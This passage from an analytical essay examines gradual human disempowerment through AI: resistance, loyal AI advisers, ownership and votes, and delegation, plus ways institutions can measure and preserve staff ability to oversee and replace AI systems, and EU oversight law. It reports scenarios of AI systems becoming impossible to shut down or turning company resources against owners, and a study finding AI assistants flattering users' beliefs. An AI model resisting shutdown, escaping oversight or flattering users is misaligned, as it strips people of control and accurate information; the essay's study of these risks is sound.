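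Resistance can begin before the danger arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. A prediction about AI might have the opposite effect, because people who expect to lose control may act in time to keep it. These expectations could become strong enough to redirect AI before any great technical breakthrough, a point he calls a "social singularity".

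He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strict rules on AI and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. If these differences last, institutions in one part of the world might keep skills that others have lost. That would make the losses more independent, and so less likely to all happen together. In the example of the ten institutions, full independence lowered the chance of all ten losses from 30% to six in a million.

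The feedback formula shows how much resistance could matter. If *g* is 0.9 and resistance cancels a third of it, the total loss falls from ten times the original loss to 2.5 times. If *g* is 1.2, cancelling a third lowers it to 0.8, and a loss that would have grown without limit levels off at five times its original size. Jedlička is right that a scenario that leaves out resistance can lead to a completely different conclusion from one that includes it.

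But resistance may depend on the need for human labour. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts. An employer would lose nothing from a strike by people whose work AI already does. If the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues is true, people will find it harder to resist as they lose more control, so they will have to act while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

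Conflict could also speed up the loss. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and who would fight to expand it. A frightened government might automate its police, and a country at war would be less willing to wait for human review. In Christiano's sudden version, conflict between states is one of the shocks that set off the final failure. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He doesn't say under what conditions resistance would win, so his objection makes the pessimistic outcome less certain but doesn't show how unlikely it is.

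Some accounts of how society could lose control expect people to resist, and describe what would make resistance difficult. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed. He also thought countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, a network of automated companies. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

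Klarna, the NIH and the judges who lost interest in risk scores all changed course while people could still do the work or make the judgment themselves. These examples therefore provide little evidence of how well people could resist after depending on AI for a generation.

### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. A coup or an AI takeover might become visible too late to stop, but a gradual loss should leave time to respond. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours mentions, as a related reason for optimism, that advanced AI could help people through the difficulty. An honest AI adviser might tell a hospital, years before anyone there noticed, that its doctors were losing a skill.

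This reply is strong if people lose control because they don't see it happening, but weaker if the cause is competition. Duvenaud argues in the same interview that a perfectly loyal personal AI would not stop the race between its user and other people with their own AIs. The firms in the layoff model understand their situation completely and still automate too much. A loyal adviser to one of them would have to tell it that automating was its best choice.

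Honest advice can also lead people into a series of gambles. Suppose a company's AI offers to build a more productive successor and truthfully warns that there is a 10% chance the successor won't share the company's aims. The company might accept if it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If it accepts ten such offers, and each carries the same independent risk, the chance that all ten successors share its aims is about 35%.

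Good advisers could help with competition itself, though. Rivals struggle to make agreements partly because they can't see whether others are keeping them. AI systems that both sides trusted could inspect each firm and report whether it had complied, without revealing trade secrets. But the firms would still need somebody to punish those who broke the agreement.

### Would ownership and votes still work?

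People who stop working may still own shares, and a fully automated company could trade at great speed, earn enormous profits and pay them to its shareholders. Critics of the production web have asked when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders. Critch's answer seems to be that the companies' real aims come from training and nobody fully understands them, so boards can't tell whether the companies still serve anyone. This answer still depends on a failure to make AI do what its owners want, although competition makes that failure more likely and harder to correct.

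Duvenaud replies that before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings similarly began with great power and became figureheads. The comparison is apt, but it is stronger evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and the British monarch lives comfortably. The people who displaced them were also human and could be persuaded to respect their property.

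Owning shares protects only people who own enough of them. Somebody with no shares and no job would depend on tax-funded support, charity or family. If only owners kept control of AI, power would be concentrated among some humans. Some critics consider this more likely than humanity as a whole losing power. Most people might not notice much difference between the two, but the remedy would differ, because they would need a fairer division of ownership and political power more than better AI.

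An election changes a government because officials, soldiers and judges accept the result and carry it out. If AI systems did these jobs and followed the law faithfully, votes might count for more than they do now, since no corrupt official could block the result. If the systems took orders from one leader, that leader could ignore an election without anyone's help. If they served the state in general, it might be unclear whether any human could overrule them. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order that has no effect, then trying to respond and failing in the same way.

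Shares and votes don't lose their force simply because people stop working, but both depend on a system that carries out what shareholders and voters decide. Today that system is mostly people. The optimistic view holds only if AI carries out those decisions at least as reliably as people do, and if somebody can check that it does.

### Does slow adoption make it safer?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to take decades to transform society. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and they are particularly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The share of organisations reporting any profit from AI has stayed flat and the number of American radiologists has grown, which both support this view. However, adoption has been much faster in some areas, including programming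 at Anthropic.

Slow change gives people time to notice problems, pass laws and keep training staff. It should also make resistance more effective, because people have more time to organise. But skills can still be lost, and as in the hypothetical hospital department, there may be no single year that looks like a crisis. If institutions take 30 years to hand over their work to AI, the last people who learned to do it unaided will be retiring around the time the handover is complete.

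### What if people would choose it?

The hardest objection is that handing decisions to AI that shares people's aims might increase their effective control, because more of what they want would happen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that such AI could do better in every respect. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. It isn't obvious what people have lost if they live longer and better under the arrangement and would endorse it after careful thought.

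One answer is that people value making their own decisions, even when somebody else would decide better. Few adults would want an expert to choose their career or spouse. This argument is weaker for public decisions, because each person has little influence over them anyway. A citizen with one vote among 50 million might reasonably give it up for a much better health service. Others would refuse on principle, and evidence about health services couldn't prove them wrong.

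Another answer, which doesn't depend on that disagreement, is that delegation would become a permanent loss of control if people had no realistic way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Many parliaments have delegated interest rates to an independent central bank, but they can change the law, and there are other economists to appoint.

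A society can estimate, at least in principle, how much the ability to withdraw from delegation is worth. Suppose it expects to gain 10 units of welfare if delegation works and to lose 50 if delegation fails and nobody can undo it. If the chance of failure is 10%, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If people can instead withdraw when they see the failure, after losing only 5, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, so the ability to withdraw is worth 4.5. If keeping enough people trained to withdraw reduces welfare by 3, the society should keep them trained. But if the chance of failure is below about 6.7%, the training reduces welfare by more than the ability is worth, and a careful society might decide to give it up.

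Irrevocable delegation can be reasonable, just as people sometimes choose to bind themselves with a constitution or a treaty. But the decision depends on knowing the chance of failure, and a society that relies on AI for its information may not be able to judge this independently. It also has to be confident about its future values. Sahoo observes that systems built around the values of one period could keep enforcing them after people's moral views had changed. A society that had delegated irrevocably in 1750 might have made slavery permanent.

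Endorsement can also be hard to interpret. Christiano notes that persuading people is much easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. If the systems that run society also influence what people want, people may endorse them for the wrong reasons. Their endorsement would mean more if they had heard serious criticism from someone who didn't depend on the same systems, and more still if they had once lived differently and could do so again. Both conditions may hold for the people who first choose to delegate, but neither might hold for their grandchildren.

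80,000 Hours makes a related distinction between a future that people choose and one they drift into. People might one day decide that AI systems are worthy successors, or live happily in a society managed by benevolent systems. 80,000 Hours warns that they could instead hand over control without meaning to, in a way that few of them would endorse. If the argument about reasonable adoption is right, this could happen because each hospital or court decides only about its own work, and nobody asks the public whether it wants the combined result.

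By the time somebody does ask, refusing may no longer be possible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people who had built a collective system much more powerful than themselves would eventually be unable to undo it, because they would have no alternative to it and the system could stop them. He added that nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back, though most of them would be AI by then. The lack of an alternative is enough for a passive loss of control, even if the system didn't try to stop them.

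## How can an institution tell whether its people could still take over?

The clinic's doctor gradually stopped catching the AI system's wrong drafts, yet the clinic's records showed that errors reaching patients fell from 4 to 3 in 1,000. The records were accurate, but they measured the doctor and the system together, and the system had improved by more than the doctor had declined. Waiting times, costs and complaints also measure the two together, so they can all improve while the doctor's skill declines, as long as the system works.

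An opinion article in Social Europe cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show how well they would work without the assistant.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation can get better at finding errors while its staff get worse at finding them alone. In the model, the organisation pays to keep its staff able to find errors, and an automated checker helps them until it fails. With a weak checker, staff and checker together find 86.8% of errors, and the staff alone find 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a strong checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The organisation bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill, but still lets the skill fade because it adds less while a good checker is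 working. Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters themselves, so the results show that the two figures can move in opposite directions but don't measure the gap in any real organisation.

### Four direct measures

Unassisted performance is how well people do the task when the AI system is switched off. To measure it, an institution can give staff cases that they have not seen before and whose answers independent experts have agreed on, then compare the results with and without the system. The colonoscopy studies measured it on real patients, who may have differed from one period to the next. Using cases of known difficulty avoids that problem. But the cases should resemble those that people would face in an emergency. A good score on familiar diseases is weak evidence that staff could take over if the system failed because an unfamiliar disease had appeared.

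According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, which is rare in medicine. Sánchez proposes similar audits wherever doctors use AI, but calls them a research question for now, because nobody knows how often to test or how large a decline must be before a test can detect it.

An institution can measure how well reviewers check a system while it is running by planting errors and counting the share they catch. Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*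 (2026) proposes that companies that delegate research to AI run a similar test, counting the planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers find.

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. If they catch 25 of 50 the following year, the hospital can't tell whether they got worse or were unlucky. If their true catch rate had fallen from 60% to 50%, two tests of this size would show a statistically significant decline only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the hospital would need to plant about 390 errors in each test. A large department could do this by combining results from many reviewers, but a small clinic would have to combine several years of results or join with other clinics.

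The hospital should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory that allows for this:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct cases has a *d′* of 1.90. One who catches 80% of errors but rejects 23% of correct cases has a *d′* of 1.58. The second reviewer catches more errors only because she rejects cases more readily, whether or not they are correct.

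Planted errors also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the images airports plant look artificial, which could make the test less useful. Asking reviewers how well they are doing can't replace these tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a programming agent and felt confident while missing its hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

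An institution has to try working without the system to learn the time and cost involved. One team could do so for a day while the others carry on as usual, and record how many cases it finishes, how many mistakes it makes and which tasks it cannot do. In the clinic, each doctor would see 20 patients a day instead of 30. After a five-day failure, 50 patients per doctor would be waiting, and if each doctor could then fit in two extra patients a day, clearing the backlog would take five working weeks. A one-day exercise will probably make the clinic look more resilient than it is, because staff can keep up by skipping lunch that day but could not do so for a month.

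The last measure is the share of decisions for which a person can give independent reasons. The institution takes a random sample of cases, gives the reviewer the original records without the AI's answer, and asks her what she would decide and why. Another expert then judges whether her reasons support her decision. The reviewer needs to decide before she sees the AI's answer, just as the judge in Texas decided before he asked for a draft. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's. This measure may underestimate experts with largely tacit knowledge, who may decide well but explain badly, so an institution should compare their results with their unassisted performance.

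### Why the override rate is not enough

Counting how often reviewers overrule the system is much easier, because the software usually logs this already, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose the system gets 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who overrules exactly those 10 has the same 1% override rate as one who overrules 10 at random and probably corrects none of the errors.

A rate close to zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, but Sánchez points out that it may also reflect an accurate system, easy cases, or a working day that leaves reviewers no opportunity to disagree. A high rate may come from people who are tired of constant alerts and dismiss them without reading them.

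*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, because somebody who never overrules a system that makes errors is not reviewing it. The comparison works over thousands of decisions but not over a hundred. At an error rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 decisions contain no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would often have nothing to overrule.

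Setting a target for how often reviewers override an algorithm could do harm. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Reviewers can easily meet such a standard by changing decisions that were right. It would be better to check samples of both overrides and acceptances to see how many were correct.

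### What conversations with AI can show

Records of what people ask AI to do are another possible source of evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and another, Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

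They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values, they mainly looked for the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment. They used a Claude model to rate, from none to severe, how much a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, how much she left moral judgments to the AI, and how much she had it make personal decisions or write personal messages for her.

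About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because the AI enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected. The other two kinds were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the AI.

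Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The figures are rough estimates. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate with severe in those cases. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If employees react the same way, a survey of how much they like their AI system would be a poor way to detect dependence.

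The study can't show whether institutions are losing control, which Sharma and colleagues did not set out to measure. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the user could have done the work alone or whether a colleague checked the result. They also filtered out purely technical uses before rating the rest, although much of what institutions delegate is technical. Their definition of disempowerment leaves out most loss of skill, which they compare to a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and is no less empowered in their sense. The clinic's doctor, who signs accurate drafts that she can't judge, has true beliefs and acts on her values, so she would probably not count as disempowered either. The low rates are therefore not evidence that institutions like hers are still in control.

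### Remedies and what they cost

If the measures show a decline, the right remedy depends on its cause. A tax on automation or a limit on the precision of AI advice would change the incentives of a whole industry, but an institution can take the following steps itself.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Main cost | Would competition erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without the system | Fading skill | Slower work, and perhaps worse decisions during practice | Yes, unless rivals must practise too |
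| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias and fading skill | Much of the time the AI would have saved | Yes, and quickly, because the saving is immediate |
| Reserved decisions | Delegation itself | The AI's benefits in those cases | Yes, unless the law or customers insist on a human decision |
| Spare staff | The delay before new people are ready | Salaries | Yes, especially since other institutions share the benefit |
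| A second supplier | Lock-in to one supplier | Another contract, and training on another system | Less, because the buyer also gains bargaining power |
| Tested exit plans | Lock-in and unnoticed dependence | Disruption during the test | Partly, because managers can keep postponing the test |

The best evidence on practice comes from aviation. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that pilots who relied on automation remained reasonably good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft, though their mental skills had weakened more. One such skill is keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015). This is discouraging for medicine and law, where most of the work is mental. But pilots who supervised the automation more actively seemed to keep these skills better, so people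 may be able to preserve some skill without doing everything by hand.

Recent practice also seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a difficult manual approach. Pilots who practise more may be keener, so the study doesn't prove that practice made the difference.

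Regular practice need not take much time. An unaided appointment takes the clinic's doctor 50% longer than one with a draft. Deciding one case in 20 unaided would reduce the number of patients she sees by about 2.4%, less than one a day. The more serious problem is that the patients she treats unaided may get worse care if the system is better than she is. She could avoid this by letting the system check her decision afterwards, or by practising on old cases. Nobody knows whether one case in 20 would be enough to maintain her skill.

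Encouraging people to practise isn't enough either. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer makes it harder for them to agree with it by default. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people and algorithms made together. If the doctor did this for every patient, she would be back to about 20 patients a day, so the clinic would probably limit it to a random sample. Those cases would also provide the independent reasons the clinic needs to measure. The experiments did not follow people for years, so they can't show whether judging first preserves skill.

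An institution can also reserve some decisions for people. Social Europe argues that AI can safely screen sources for a government's advisers but should not draft the options in a minister's brief, because the wording affects what the minister will consider and no later event shows whether it was wrong. This criterion is sensible because delegation is most dangerous where mistakes don't come to light, but the article gives no evidence that such boundaries last. AI can also influence a reserved decision indirectly. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score. A minister who writes her own options from an AI's summary of the evidence may be influenced similarly.

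An institution needs spare staff because training takes time. Suppose a hospital needs 10 specialists if its system fails, 10% of its specialists leave each year, and new ones take four years to train. If it has exactly 10 when the system fails, it will have about seven by the fourth year, before the first trainee qualifies. To still have 10 at that point, it needs to start with 14. Gan and Gan use the same arithmetic to argue that a promise to retrain people is not a reserve.

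Their model also shows why institutions keep too few skilled people. With a checker of medium quality, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors keeps enough skill to find 50% of them when the checker fails. One that bears only 30% of the harm keeps enough to find 23%. But even an organisation that bears all the harm may keep too little skill if its checker is very good, because letting the skill go then makes financial sense. Requiring such an organisation to be able to find at least half of all errors would raise its costs by about 15%.

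An institution with a second AI supplier still depends on AI, and the second supplier protects it against losing the first only if the two don't fail together. Suppose each system is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about one day in 27 years. If half of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as the same underlying model or data centre, both will be down at once for nearly two days a year.

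An exit plan has to specify what the institution will stop doing as well as who will take over. A hospital could postpone routine appointments or send more doubtful cases for a second opinion. In the model, staff used to the strong checker find only 21.5% of errors without it if they accept false alarms in 5% of correct cases, and 50.6% if they accept them in 20%. The higher rate means four times as many false alarms, so the hospital should test in advance whether it could handle them. The evidence that such exercises remedy dependence on AI is mostly by analogy with other industries.

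### When the law requires human oversight

A legal requirement could protect these remedies from competition, because it would bind every institution. The most important example is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

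These abilities come close to effective control, but they don't include being able to work without the system. A hospital can have a button that stops the system, and staff who know when to press it, but still be unable to treat its patients afterwards. The Act also assesses systems one at a time, as Social Europe objects, but an institution may come to depend on dozens of systems that each look harmless.

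The duties are not yet in force, so nobody can judge from experience whether Article 14 works. Sánchez reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use it, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each decision. Fourteen emphasise that people must be free to override the algorithm, although research suggests that people often override it when it is right. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Some suggest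 giving reviewers explanations of the algorithm's output, but Green finds that explanations tend not to help people notice its mistakes.

His more important objection is that such rules give legitimacy to systems that people can't oversee. Having a person make the final decision reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

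Green proposes requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. He doesn't want governments to leave decisions to algorithms alone.

One reply is that Article 14 is stricter than the rules Green criticises most. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who merely approves everything would not satisfy it. This answers Green's objection to nominal involvement, but the paper concedes that "effective" has no agreed threshold. A regulator would therefore find it hard to prove that a hospital's oversight had failed.

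People may also oversee algorithms better than Green suggests. He acknowledges a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Whether an override counts as a mistake can depend on the purpose of the decision. Virginia's judges, for example, may have made sentences fairer by departing from young defendants' risk scores.

Newer research doesn't settle the argument. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, so both Green and his critics have little evidence from real workplaces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective only if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Regulators who adopted that definition would have to ask for results, such as the share of planted errors caught,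 instead of accepting a description of who signs what.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without it. American nuclear regulation specifies both for reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter and pass a test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the job. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, where the required amount of practice would depend on the share of errors they must be able to catch unaided.
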